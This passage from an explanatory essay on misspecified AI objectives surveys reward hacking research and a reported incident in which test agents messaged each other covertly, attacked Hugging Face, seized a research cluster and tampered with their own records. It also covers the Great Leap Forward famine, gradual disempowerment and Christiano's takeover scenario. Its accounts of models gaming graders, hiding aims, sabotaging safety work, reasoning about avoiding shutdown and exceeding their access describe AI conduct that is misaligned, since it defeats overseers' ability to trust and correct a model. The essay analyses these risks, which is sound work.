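Still, training might produce an agent that cares about reward. If a developer trains a model on thousands of different tasks, the grader may be all they have in common, so working out what it rewards could help with every task. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a test of this by OpenAI and Apollo Research. The researchers trained a model called o3 to hold particular assumptions about what users and developers prefer and what the grading algorithm rewards, then looked at what it did when these conflicted. It strongly favoured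 the grader, and more so as training progressed. This is evidence against the view that models are indifferent to reward, although doing what a grader rewards is very different from seizing control of the grader.

### Useful for most goals, but how useful?

In *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024), David Thorstad argues that the theorems fall far short of showing that AI would disempower humanity. Turner and colleagues' definition counts even Pac-Man avoiding a ghost as keeping power. A means can also be useful for most goals without being worth pursuing whatever the consequences. Money helps with almost everything, but few people rob banks, because robbery is risky and most people care about other things too. Turner and colleagues' theorem also describes optimal policies, and Turner has since warned against using it to predict what trained networks will do.

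J. Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) considers a superintelligent agent with random desires. In a single decision, the agent is as likely to prefer one outcome as another, so it has no general tendency to choose survival. Over a series of decisions, Gallow finds three biases: towards leaving less to chance, towards preserving its own desires, and towards having more choices later. He finds no bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, and concludes that the argument gives at best weak support to the claim that superintelligence probably leads to catastrophe. However, an agent that preserves its own desires would resist a correction to its objective.

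But nobody would give a country's AI system a random goal, so claims about most goals matter less here than claims about the particular goal it is given. A system that minimises emissions over 30 years clearly benefits from staying on for 30 years, and Gallow's and Thorstad's arguments are compatible with that. The bigger uncertainties are whether the trained system would plan that far ahead and how much resisting correction would interfere with its goal. Marklund and colleagues' theorem doesn't settle either question, because it concerns harm from capable pursuit of a wrong objective, whether or not the system seeks power.

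### When learned cheating spreads

Experiments can at least show whether learning to cheat on small tasks leads to worse misconduct. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a test that used programming tasks from the company's real training runs. They told a pretrained language model about ways to cheat, either in extra training documents or in the prompt. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks they knew a model could cheat on.

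The model learned to cheat, and its misconduct scores rose on all the researchers' evaluations around the point where its cheating succeeded in more than 2 percent of attempts. When the researchers asked about its goals, about half of its answers included reasoning about how to appear aligned while hiding other aims. In one example, described in The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, it reasoned that revealing its goal of hacking Anthropic's servers would get it shut down, then made up a harmless-sounding answer. When they asked it to help write code for the safety study itself, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time.

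The comparison runs make it likely that the rewarded cheating caused the change. When the researchers trained a model on the same tasks but penalised cheating, its misconduct scores did not rise. The documents about cheating did not raise them by themselves either. The researchers also tried several remedies:

| Change to training | Effect on misconduct |
|---|---|
| Penalise cheating | No increase |
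| Train afterwards on people's ratings of answers | Good behaviour in chat, but misconduct remains in programming tasks |
| Forbid cheating in the prompt while still rewarding it | Much higher |
| Say in the prompt that cheating is allowed | 75 to 90 percent lower, although the model cheats more than 99 percent of the time |

The last remedy is called inoculation prompting. One explanation for why it works is that a model rewarded for breaking a rule learns to be a rule-breaker, while a model given permission learns to cheat only when permitted. Rogero writes that researchers don't understand well why the method works, and that later work found gaps in it. Anthropic's researchers recommend it only as one defence among several. The second remedy is more worrying for anyone who approves an AI system after interviewing it, because the resulting model would have behaved well in the interview.

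*School of Reward Hacks* (2025), by Mia Taylor and colleagues, used milder examples and a simpler method. The researchers trained models to imitate about 1,000 examples they had written, in which an assistant gamed the stated scoring rule on harmless tasks such as writing short poems and simple functions. The strongest model tested, GPT-4.1, then gamed new tasks as well and preferred graders who knew less. About 12 percent of its answers to unrelated open-ended questions were harmful or hostile, such as fantasies of ruling as a dictator. When told it would soon be shut down, it sometimes described attempts to avoid this. A control model trained on honest answers to the same tasks did not change in this way, and the effect was weaker in smaller models.

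Answers about resisting shutdown are weaker evidence than attempts to resist it, and a model trained to copy a cheat may only be role-playing a villain. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* came closer to testing action by measuring how often models cheated on tasks. After models learned to cheat on tasks where this did minor harm, their rate of successful cheating on tasks where it did serious harm rose from 28 to 78 percent. Training only on tasks with no oversight raised the rate of cheating that required evading oversight from 23 to 50 percent. But all the tasks were synthetic and similar in structure, which makes it easier for cheating to carry over from one to another.

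Models don't always learn to cheat. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* tried many versions of reinforcement learning on programming tasks, and the models learned to cheat very slowly or not at all unless the prompt told them to look for ways to cheat. Anthropic had also given its model a head start in learning to cheat. The two results are compatible, because a model has to find a cheat before training can reward it, and more capable models are better at finding cheats.

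Cheating doesn't usually come from misunderstanding the task, either. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that models could recognise that users didn't want the cheating, and disavowed it when asked, but cheated anyway. On one of METR's tasks, according to Rogero, a model cheated in 80 percent of attempts. The rate stayed at 80 percent when the prompt included "Please do not cheat", and rose to 95 percent when the prompt asked the model to use only methods the designer had probably intended.

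### The break-in at Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how far an AI can go to cheat on a test, even when nobody has told it to attack anyone. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. An agent had to break into practice software and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, to prove it had succeeded. OpenAI ran the test with weaker safeguards than its public products have, to measure the models' full abilities.

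Some of the benchmark's tasks were impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 22 percent of the benchmark but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident. The agents weren't supposed to be able to communicate, but they found a way to exchange messages through a shared internal system and then got onto the internet.

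Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give the fullest outside account in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They work for METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, and spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. A few agents coordinated much of the work and assigned tasks to others. Of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent joined. Many noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined because it might help everyone cheat and because other agents were doing it.

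According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their work would be checked, not to steal answers. Within hours, the agents had found a general way to work out the flags without completing the tasks, but they had read that the scorer would also check how they obtained each flag. They hoped that data on Hugging Face would show them how this check worked. OpenAI puts more emphasis on agents looking online for solutions, which it calls a primary driver, but it also describes agents that continued for days after they had the right flag. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

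Much of the activity stopped on July 12, when a large group of agents' runs ended at the same time. Wijk and colleagues could not establish why. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on July 13. Other agents turned back to OpenAI's own systems and gained full control of a research cluster on July 19. A security alert that day led OpenAI to stop the test runs, and the company later locked away the model mainly responsible. OpenAI could have acted sooner, since one of its teams had noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings.

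Parts of this look like instrumental convergence. OpenAI found that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and collected access and credentials that might be useful to the group later. After the company rebuilt the shared system in early July, agents soon found another way to exchange messages. Wijk and colleagues examined the records of some agents and found that at least 20 percent of them showed clear interest in tampering with those records, and about 7 percent succeeded on a small scale. A system that can falsify its own records is harder to correct, whatever its reason for falsifying them.

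But the agents did not behave like Omohundro's chess robot. Some risked their own runs, and sometimes crashed them, to gather information for the others. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the stated reason for tampering was always to fool the automatic scorer, not people. OpenAI's account describes agents that refused to take part and some that tried to stop others from moving private data, but none that tried to stop OpenAI from ending their runs. These agents were trying to get a passing grade, although they gained a lot of power in doing so.

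OpenAI traces part of the behaviour to training. It found that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings for ways to cheat during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had rewarded some of this. In later tests, the tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI used the instructions and software that surround its public ChatGPT models. The company is now training models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible, which gives them an honest way to finish. Officials who demand an impossible national target would put a planner in much the same position as the agents with the 198 unsolved tasks.

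### How often current models cheat

Published hacking rates vary widely, mostly because the models and the tests differ. The newest comparison is a public tracker that the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Its announcement (Gray Swan, 2026) puts the lowest rates between 0.7 and 9.5 percent, all for models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but gives no figures for the worst models. Two press reports, one from the Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg and the other iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, both give a range of 0.8 to 62.8 percent. They may share a source, since iAfrica drew on a TechCrunch article.

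The table sets these figures beside three from Rogero's survey.

| Model | Test | Hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Gray Swan's 25 scenarios | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Gray Swan's 25 scenarios | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | Gray Swan's 25 scenarios | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gray Swan's 25 scenarios | 62.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | METR, early version of a programming test | About 80% of attempts |
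| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | Cursor, programming benchmark | 63% of successful solutions |
| Various coding agents | Transluce, records of real use | Nearly 2% of sessions with severe misconduct |

Only the first four rows are comparable. The Cursor figure counts successful solutions in which the model looked up a known answer instead of working it out. Transluce counted serious cases of agents lying about their success or weakening the checks on their work. Gray Swan says it funds its own public tests and controls the findings, but it also sells testing to AI companies. The 25 scenarios are also a small sample of the ways to cheat.

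Within Gray Swan's test, models of roughly the same generation cheated at rates ranging from 0.8 to 62.8 percent, which suggests that developers have a good deal of control over how often their models cheat. The evidence on whether more capable models cheat more is mixed. Rogero cites two studies in which they generally did, except for one company's models in each, and a third in which they cheated less. He finds clearer evidence that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways.

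A low rate of cheating also offers less protection than it seems to when a system acts very often. A planner that made 1,000 decisions a day and cheated in 0.8 percent of them would cheat eight times a day. The risk of permanent harm depends less on the rate than on the worst thing the system would do, which a test made of short scenarios is unlikely to reveal.

### Bad brakes or an early bid for power?

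In *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier*, the economist Daron Acemoglu compares the AI in the Hugging Face incident to a car with a splendid engine whose steering and brakes don't work. He thinks the usual interpretation, that the car has a mind of its own and wants to take the wheel from an inferior driver, is wrong. He argues that AI companies train one general model on a series of narrow measures, such as user approval, completed tasks and test scores, and that each round of training may distort how the model behaves elsewhere. He calls the result "distorted intelligence" and says he sees no compelling evidence that better trained and monitored models would escape human control.

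OpenAI called the incident a warning shot for loss of control. Rogero works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, and he sees a pattern of escalation. When developers block one way to cheat, agents often look for another, and in this case they ended up attacking other companies. If the pattern continues, closing loopholes one at a time will mostly produce agents that can exploit smaller loopholes.

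Both sides blame imperfect measures, so they disagree mainly about whether better measures and training would be enough. The hundredfold drop in OpenAI's later tests and the low rates in Gray Swan's tracker support Acemoglu's view. Anthropic's experiment also partly supports him, because training on a flawed measure in programming distorted the model's behaviour elsewhere, much as he suspects. But the same experiment produced deception and sabotage, which are stranger than a mechanical fault like bad brakes. Acemoglu admits that these models are too complex for anyone to be sure his explanation is right.

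He recommends simpler measures and AI applications that each do one narrow job, such as legal work. That approach wouldn't have been enough by itself in ExploitGym, where the tasks were already narrow and the scoring rule was simple. It would also rule out most societal-level objectives, such as raising a country's GDP, because they are too broad.

If Acemoglu is right, a misdirected planner could do enormous damage but would not try to avoid correction, so people could still fix it once they noticed. The agents that falsified their own records are hard to reconcile with this view, even if they meant to deceive only a scorer.

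## How harm builds up while the measures look good

People may take years to notice that a system is doing harm if its figures look good. During the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign to industrialise China within a few years, officials reported record harvests in 1958. Over the next three years, the deadliest famine in history killed between 16.5 and 45 million people. Although no computers were involved, it is one of the clearest cases of gamed figures contributing to mass death.

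### Record harvests on paper

Officials had good reason to exaggerate. A purge in 1957 and 1958 had branded nearly half a million people as enemies of the regime, including many local officials, often for criticising the state's grain policy. Mao also pushed aside cautious leaders and promoted enthusiastic ones.

*Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations*, a preliminary draft by Fan, Xiong and Zhou (2016), describes the contest that followed. In June 1958, a commune in Henan province claimed a wheat yield of about 15 tonnes a hectare, close to what the best fields in the world produce today. By September, officials in Qinghai claimed 64 tonnes of wheat a hectare, and officials in Guangdong claimed 450 tonnes of rice. All 22 provinces in the draft's data overstated their 1958 harvest, from 13 percent in Jilin to 308 percent in Shandong.

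Discounting a measure works only if you know roughly how wrong it is. The country's leaders knew that the reports were inflated and tried to allow for it. The vice-premier in charge of agriculture discounted them and told Mao that the harvest was about 425 million tonnes, and at least 375 million, but the true figure was about 200 million.

He and Wu (2025), in *The Shadow Cost of State Violence*, and Fan and colleagues explain how the false figures turned into hunger:

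1. The state demanded 80 to 90 percent of each area's surplus grain, and it calculated the surplus from the reported harvest.
2. Believing that China had too much grain, the government cut the area sown with it from 134 million hectares in 1957 to 116 million in 1959. It also exported a record 4.16 million tonnes in 1959.
3. About 41 million people, a fifth of the farm workforce, left farming between 1957 and 1958, many of them to make iron and steel.
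4. Between 1957 and 1959, output fell by 13 percent while the state took 40 percent more grain.
5. When villages couldn't deliver, officials accused farmers of hiding grain, searched their homes and cut off their rations. The alternative was to admit that the reports were false.

Overstating a harvest by 30 percent can be enough to cause hunger. Suppose a county grows 100 tonnes of grain, needs 70 to feed its people and must hand over 80 percent of its reported surplus. If it reports honestly, it gives up 24 tonnes and keeps 76. If it claims a harvest of 130, it gives up 48 and keeps 52, which is 18 tonnes less than its people need.

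### How much did the false figures matter?

Economists broadly agree that the state took too much grain, but they disagree about why. Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, blamed officials' ambition. They compared provinces run by full members of the Communist Party's Central Committee with those run by alternate members, who had more to gain from promotion. The alternates took more grain, and Kung and Chen concluded that political rank could explain about 17 percent of the excess death rate.

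That figure is no longer safe to use. In a 2023 *Expression of Concern*, the *American Political Science Review* warned that the article may contain errors that make its core findings unreliable, and that the original data are unavailable. In *The Emperor Strikes Back*, Kung (2014) re-examined the question by comparing officials who ranked near the line between the two kinds of membership. Among them, he found a gap in grain procurement three times as large as the average gap between the two groups.

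Separate evidence from He and Wu points to fear more than ambition. They collected records of the purge for about 1,400 counties. Officials in counties with more victims were more likely to exaggerate harvests, and they took more grain. The predicted death rate in a famine year was 26 per thousand people in a lightly purged county (55 victims) and 28 per thousand in a heavily purged one (226 victims). The effect is modest, though He and Wu think they may be underestimating it.

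Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, explain the famine without assuming that anyone lied. They calculate that after the state took its share of the 1959 harvest, rural people still had an average of 2,329 calories a day, almost three times what they needed to stay alive, so the food must have been distributed very unevenly. Surprisingly, more people died in the provinces that grew more food per person.

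Meng and colleagues trace this to quotas that the government set in advance, based on past harvests. For example, suppose two regions have the same population, and each needs to keep 60 tonnes to feed its people. The first usually grows 200 tonnes, so its quota is 140. The second usually grows 100, so its quota is 40. If both harvests fall by 15 percent and the quotas stay the same, the first region keeps 30 tonnes and the second keeps 45, so the famine is worse in the region with better farmland. Meng and colleagues estimate that this mechanism accounts for 32 to 43 percent of the deaths.

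County records from He and Wu suggest that less food was available. In their data, average grain retention in the famine years fell below 165 kilograms a person, or about 1,620 calories a day. The two studies measure slightly different things, but the gap is large enough to cast some doubt on how plentiful food was.

Fan and colleagues also dispute that the quotas were inherently rigid. When floods ruined crops along the Yangtze in 1954, the government cut Hubei province's quota from 1.95 to 1.5 million tonnes and sent in grain. Quotas followed harvests in every year they checked from 1954 to 1962 except 1959 and 1960. They take the exceptions as a sign that the government didn't know how large the harvests were in those two years. They also find that provincial officials returned more grain to villages in the worst-hit provinces from 1959, so people close to the famine apparently knew about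 it by then, but the central government didn't begin systematic relief there until 1961.

Fan and colleagues infer what the government knew from what it did. Some historians, including Frank Dikötter, think Mao knew much more. A few local officials reported shortages in 1959. The central government told them to find their own solutions, and some months later the officials reported that everything was under control.

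Bad weather, the loss of farm workers, weak incentives on collective farms, waste in communal kitchens and a policy of feeding the cities first also contributed. False reports made some of these causes worse by encouraging the government to move workers off the land and sow less grain.

### How the famine ended

The government had shut down almost every other way of learning about the harvest. It had banned private grain markets, so prices could not rise to signal a shortage. Newspapers printed the record yields. Local leaders controlled the statistical offices. The head of the national bureau advised provincial directors to report whatever pleased their leaders but keep the real figures in case anyone asked. In 1959, the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the false reporting in a letter to Mao, who purged him.

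News of the famine finally reached Mao from outside the normal reports. In October 1960, he learned that at least a million people had died in Xinyang, a district of Henan, between October 1959 and April 1960. He sent colleagues to see the countryside and asked his bodyguards to visit their home villages and report back. In early 1961, Liu Shaoqi, the party's second-ranking leader, spent two months in his home province. According to Fan and colleagues, the leadership did not grasp the scale of the disaster until then.

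The government then reversed most of its policies. It sent workers back to the land, took less grain, and raised grain imports from about 66,000 tonnes in 1960 to 5.8 million in 1961. Meng and colleagues date the first relief measures earlier, to the summer of 1960, but agree that large shipments of grain to the countryside ended the famine in 1961. Fan and colleagues estimate that deaths fell from about ten million in 1960 to about two million in 1961, even though villages had less grain of their own than in either of the previous two years.

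The correction came terribly late, but it worked because people could still visit villages and see what was happening, and because the leadership had a reason to care about what they saw. Fan and colleagues argue that Mao could not have ignored the deaths of millions of peasants, because peasants were his party's base of support and famines had helped bring down Chinese dynasties. In each of two well-known accounts of how AI could go wrong slowly, one of these two conditions is missing.

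### When looking no longer helps

*What failure looks like*, a 2019 essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, distinguishes goals that are easy to measure from goals that aren't. Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many approaches and keep the ones that work, but helping Bob work out whether he should vote for Alice is much harder to do by trial and error, because there is no quick result to check. Similarly, reported crime is easier to measure than actual crime, and wealth on paper is easier to measure than control over resources.

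Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so Christiano expects it to widen the gap between how well we can pursue goals that are easy to measure and how well we can pursue goals that are hard to measure. Police forces would reduce complaints and raise people's reported sense of security, at first by preventing crime and eventually by hiding failures and suppressing complaints. Companies would raise profits, eventually by manipulating customers and regulators.

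People would notice some of this and fix it with better measures and new rules, as they do now. But as the systems became more complex, the fixes would become too hard for people to design, and they would hand that job to AI systems that also pursue something measurable. Liu Shaoqi's visit would be useless if what the villagers and guides told him, and the report he wrote afterwards, had all passed through systems that had learned to satisfy visitors.

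Christiano doubts there would be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. He says people "really will be getting richer for a while" and experts would disagree about whether the situation was good. In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he describes the most likely dangerous world as one where very few humans understand the most important domains.

The essay contains no data, and Christiano grants that any precise vision of catastrophe is very unlikely to come true. He expects repairs to flawed measures to stop working, but so far they still work. For example, YouTube's recommendation system originally favoured videos that people clicked on, and the company later changed it to take account of what viewers said they liked.

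### Models trained to win an audience

A 2025 experiment tested one part of this story, whether training a model to score well on a measure also makes it deceptive. In *Moloch's Bargain*, Batu El and James Zou of Stanford University trained small language models to sell products, win elections and attract attention on social media. ("Moloch" is a nickname for competition that makes everyone sacrifice something they value.) Another language model played the audiences and chose between competing messages, and the training taught each model to write more like the winning messages.

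| Task | Measured success | What increased with it |
|---|---|---|
| Selling products | Sales up 6.3% | Deceptive marketing, up 14.0% |
| Winning votes | Vote share up 4.9% | Disinformation, up 22.3%; populist rhetoric, up 12.5% |
| Social media | Engagement up 7.5% | Disinformation, up 188.6%; encouragement of harmful behaviour, up 16.3% |

The models became more deceptive despite instructions to stay truthful. Nobody rewarded lying itself, but the models presumably learned it because some of the winning messages exaggerated.

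These are relative increases, so the near-tripling of disinformation could have started from a low rate. Simulated voters may also be easier to fool than real ones, or fooled by different things. The experiment also left out the lawsuits and angry customers that real companies face.

In the election result, one candidate with a trained model gains 4.9 percent. If both candidates use one, neither should gain on average, because the total number of votes is fixed, but voters get more disinformation from both. Either candidate who stopped would then lose votes, so each has a reason to continue even though neither benefits.

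### An economy that needs people less

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, addresses the second condition, that leaders have reasons to care. They argue that AI could lead to an existential catastrophe through small steps, without a sudden leap in capability or an openly hostile system.

The argument starts from the premise that companies, governments and cultures serve people both because people can vote and choose what to buy, and because these institutions need them. An economy needs workers, a state needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to create it and pass it on. A strike works because the factory can't run without the strikers. If AI systems did most of the work, fought the wars and produced most of what people read and watch, only votes and purchases would be left to protect human interests.

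This is the extremal form of Goodhart's law. Growth has mostly been good for people in a world where producing more meant employing and paying them. Nobody has tested whether it would still be good for them in an economy that can grow without their work. The invented figures below show how growth might stop benefiting people.

| Size of the economy | Share that goes to people | People's income |
|---|---|---|
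| 100 | 60% | 60 |
| 200 | 45% | 90 |
| 400 | 20% | 80 |
| 800 | 5% | 40 |

GDP doubles at every step, so a government that watched only GDP would see nothing wrong in any row. People are richer at first, and when the economy has quadrupled they are still better off than at the start. By the last row, they have lost a third of their original income and nearly all their bargaining power.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the three systems affect each other, so a government may not tax the machines and share the proceeds, even in an economy rich enough to support everyone in comfort on 5 percent of its output. A government that no longer depends on its citizens' taxes has less reason to share, as political scientists have argued about states that live on oil. Companies that own the machines can pay for lobbying. If AI systems also produce most of the news, people may not hear much about what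 they are losing.

In a follow-up essay, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit replied to critics that people who accept the problem in one area tend to assume that another will solve it. They expect the state to fix the economy, voters to control the state, and a healthy culture to inform the voters. He called this a shell game because each answer only moves the problem. This is a fair reply to anyone who relies on one institution that AI has also changed, but it doesn't show that all of them would fail together. Democracies have extended pensions and health care to many people who don't work, so economic usefulness has never been the only source of political power.

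### Many small harms and one final shock

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes between decisive and accumulative existential risks from AI. A decisive risk is a single overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An accumulative risk builds up from many smaller harms, including manipulation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and economic upheaval. None of these harms is existential alone, but together they weaken society until it can't survive a shock it would once have withstood.

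Suppose a severe shock, such as a pandemic or a war, happens once every ten years. If a healthy society has a 0.1 percent chance of never recovering from each one, the risk over a century is about 1 percent. If accumulated damage raises the chance to 5 percent, the risk over a century is about 40 percent, even though the shocks are no worse. Investigators would probably blame the collapse on the last shock rather than on the accumulated damage.

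*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one such path. As capable AI comes into wide use, it displaces people from paid work until many can't afford basic necessities. No single system causes this, so fixing any one model would do little to prevent it. The paper concludes that much of the protection would have to come from managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met.

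Collapse and disempowerment are different outcomes. Kulveit and colleagues describe a world where the machines may do very well but people don't. In Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario, society breaks down, and data centres and chip factories would probably fail too. That would be a catastrophe, but survivors might be able to rebuild, with no AI economy to prevent it.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of both accounts, notes that gradual scenarios assume, openly or not, that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. This is a strong assumption, because advanced chips depend on factories, mines and shipping in many countries, and the unrest that comes with mass poverty would disrupt all of them. The assumption is easier to defend if people stay fairly comfortable as they lose influence, but then it is harder to say that a catastrophe has occurred.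 A comfortable population could still have permanently lost its long-term potential if it could never again change how its society was run.

### Does an AI have to seek power?

All of these accounts depend on something making the damage permanent. In *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, Clarke (2020) proposed five mechanisms that could lock in the slow failure Christiano describes. Critics replied that only one of them would lock it in, and that this one is just AI seeking power, as instrumental convergence predicts.

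| Mechanism | How it could keep people stuck | The critics' answer |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term incentives | Whoever gives up a profitable system loses to those who keep it | People already have this problem, and time alone wouldn't make it much worse |
| Regulatory capture | AI companies gain control over the rules | The trouble is then the companies' values, not a misaligned AI |
| Genuine ambiguity | People can't agree that anything is wrong | Also an old problem, with no reason to become permanent |
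| Dependence and lost skills | Nobody can run essential services without AI | AI becomes hard to remove, but people can still repair it |
| Opposition | AI systems work against attempts to take back control | This is power-seeking |

The answer on dependence is the strongest. Modern cities can't survive without electricity, yet engineers replace power stations all the time. If AI systems accept changes to their objectives, a society that relies on them completely can still improve them. Climate change is a less comforting example. Governments have known about the harm for decades and still depend on fossil fuels, though they have begun to switch.

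The critics' argument is weak where it relies on "people" to repair the system, because those who see the problem may be unable or afraid to act. In 1959, millions of Chinese villagers knew that there was no hidden grain, and provincial officials apparently knew it too. The villagers had no power to change the quotas, and the officials were afraid to try. *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that most of humanity will lose the means to get systems repaired, in which case knowing how to repair them would not help.

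Competition can also block a repair that everyone wants. Christiano expects countries that slow down AI to fall behind economically and militarily, so each might keep going while hoping that the others would stop. But competition is rarely permanent. Rivals sometimes reach an agreement, as they did over the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and sometimes one side wins and no longer has rivals to fear. If the AI systems still obeyed, the winner could correct them, and the loss would be permanent only if the winner didn't want to, perhaps because a small group had come to like ruling a population it no longer needed. That would be a lasting dystopia caused by humans seeking power, without any AI doing so.

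Part of the disagreement is about what counts as power-seeking. Christiano writes that attempts to fix the problem would eventually meet opposition from "the collective optimization of millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals". None of the systems would have to plan a takeover. If companies grow when their AI systems lobby well against regulation and shrink when their systems don't lobby, opposition to regulation will grow across the economy each year. Critics can call this power-seeking and say it supports their view, but a developer who tested each model for a desire to take over might find none.

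If no AI resists change, no small group benefits and people keep some political power, it is hard to see what would preserve a bad arrangement for centuries. The critics are probably right that gradual harm would last that long only if someone or something defended the result. They are less convincing when they say the gradual buildup is not dangerous without such a defender, because it determines how well people could respond to an AI that did seek power.

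In the second half of his essay, Christiano describes how the two could combine. Some AI systems come to seek influence, and they behave well for as long as that is the best way to get it. Tests don't remove them, since they will try to pass. Meanwhile, people let automated systems run more of the police, the army and the economy, until society could no longer recover if many of those systems failed at once. Then a war or natural disaster sets off the first failures, and the influence-seeking systems no longer have a reason to cooperate. By contrast, China recovered in 1961 partly because it could send millions of workers back to villages where people still knew how to farm without machines.

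## What authority such a system would need and what could stop it

An AI system can harm a whole country only if its choices take effect across that country. In Christiano's account, people gradually hand AI systems control of the police, the army and the economy. As far as is publicly known, governments have handed over very little so far.

### From advice to action

The same model can have very different amounts of authority, depending on what happens to its output.

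| Authority | What the system does | What people do | Public example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis | Sorts information or makes forecasts | Decide what to do about it | Britain's Consult tool sorts the public's responses to government consultations |
| Advice | Proposes a decision | Accept, change or ignore it | The United Arab Emirates announced in 2025 that AI would suggest changes to its laws |
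| Approval | Prepares a decision that takes effect once someone signs it | Sign or refuse | Albania's planned procurement system |
| Action | Decides and acts | Review the results later, if at all | Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which used a simple formula and no AI |

Central banks belong mostly in the first row. They use machine learning to forecast inflation and to search large amounts of text, but committees of people still set interest rates.

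Albania appeared to go much further in September 2025, when its prime minister, Edi Rama, made a chatbot, Diella, a "minister". He said Diella would manage and award all public tenders, and the government gave no details of human oversight, according to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*. Rama later said he was not delegating final decisions, El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026) reports. A year after the appointment, the head of the procurement agency said the project was still in development and officials had only just finished writing its technical specifications. ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026) adds that the government had never named anyone who would be legally responsible for Diella's decisions.

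The official plan now keeps people in charge. In a speech on the 2027 budget, published in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama said the government was ready to start building the new system. In its summary, the agency promises that technology will support every step and that people will still make the decisions. Rama has also promised that anyone with concerns will be able to check the process by hand, according to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*.

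However, Diella is also meant to oversee technical specifications, spending limits and the evaluation of bids, so an official who signs at the end may have little left to decide.

Procurement also has measures that a system could game. In the same speech, Rama said that tenders without competition had fallen from 31 percent of the total in 2012 to 2.4 percent. A system rewarded for lowering that figure could accept sham bids from firms that never meant to win, because a rigged tender with several bidders still counts as competitive. Prosecutors allege that officials at the agency that built Diella rigged tenders for a criminal group, but there is no sign that anyone used Diella to do this.

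Robodebt is the clearest case here of a government acting on a calculation with little human checking. The Australian government took people's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year, and compared the result with the income those people had reported while claiming benefits. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then had no income and claimed benefits in the second half. The formula assigned them A$1,000 every fortnight, so they seemed to have hidden earnings. The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. The scheme ran for more than three years before legal challenges ended it.

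None of these systems is an AI pursuing a national objective without supervision. A few well-known cases can't rule one out elsewhere, particularly in military or intelligence work, which governments keep secret.

### The case that governments will never grant it

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known argument that society will keep control, in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, and most slowly where mistakes could do serious harm. They reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as by predicting crime or child abuse, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. One of the more complex tools, for detecting sepsis in hospital patients, missed two-thirds of cases. It had looked accurate in testing partly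 because it considered whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a clue that would come too late in practice.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main point about reward hacking is that a system has to earn authority. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it run a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor also mention the boat race, and expect agents trained that way to be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world. An agent can't learn economic policy through millions of attempts, because society won't tolerate the failed ones.

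Politics adds further obstacles. No government pursues only GDP. A finance minister who raised output by neglecting pensioners would face opposition from the health minister, the courts and eventually pensioners at the polls. Even a prime minister who wanted to hand over the economy would need laws, budgets and the cooperation of thousands of officials, and the next government could take back control. In Albania, the opposition has already asked the Constitutional Court who is responsible for Diella's decisions.

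This argument is strong for the next few years, and nothing in Albania's experience contradicts it, but it is weaker as a permanent guarantee. The essay *AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first and still come to differ from those of past technologies. Small tests can also miss failures that appear only at scale. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, the smaller traffic agents let the car merge, and only the larger ones left it on the slip road.

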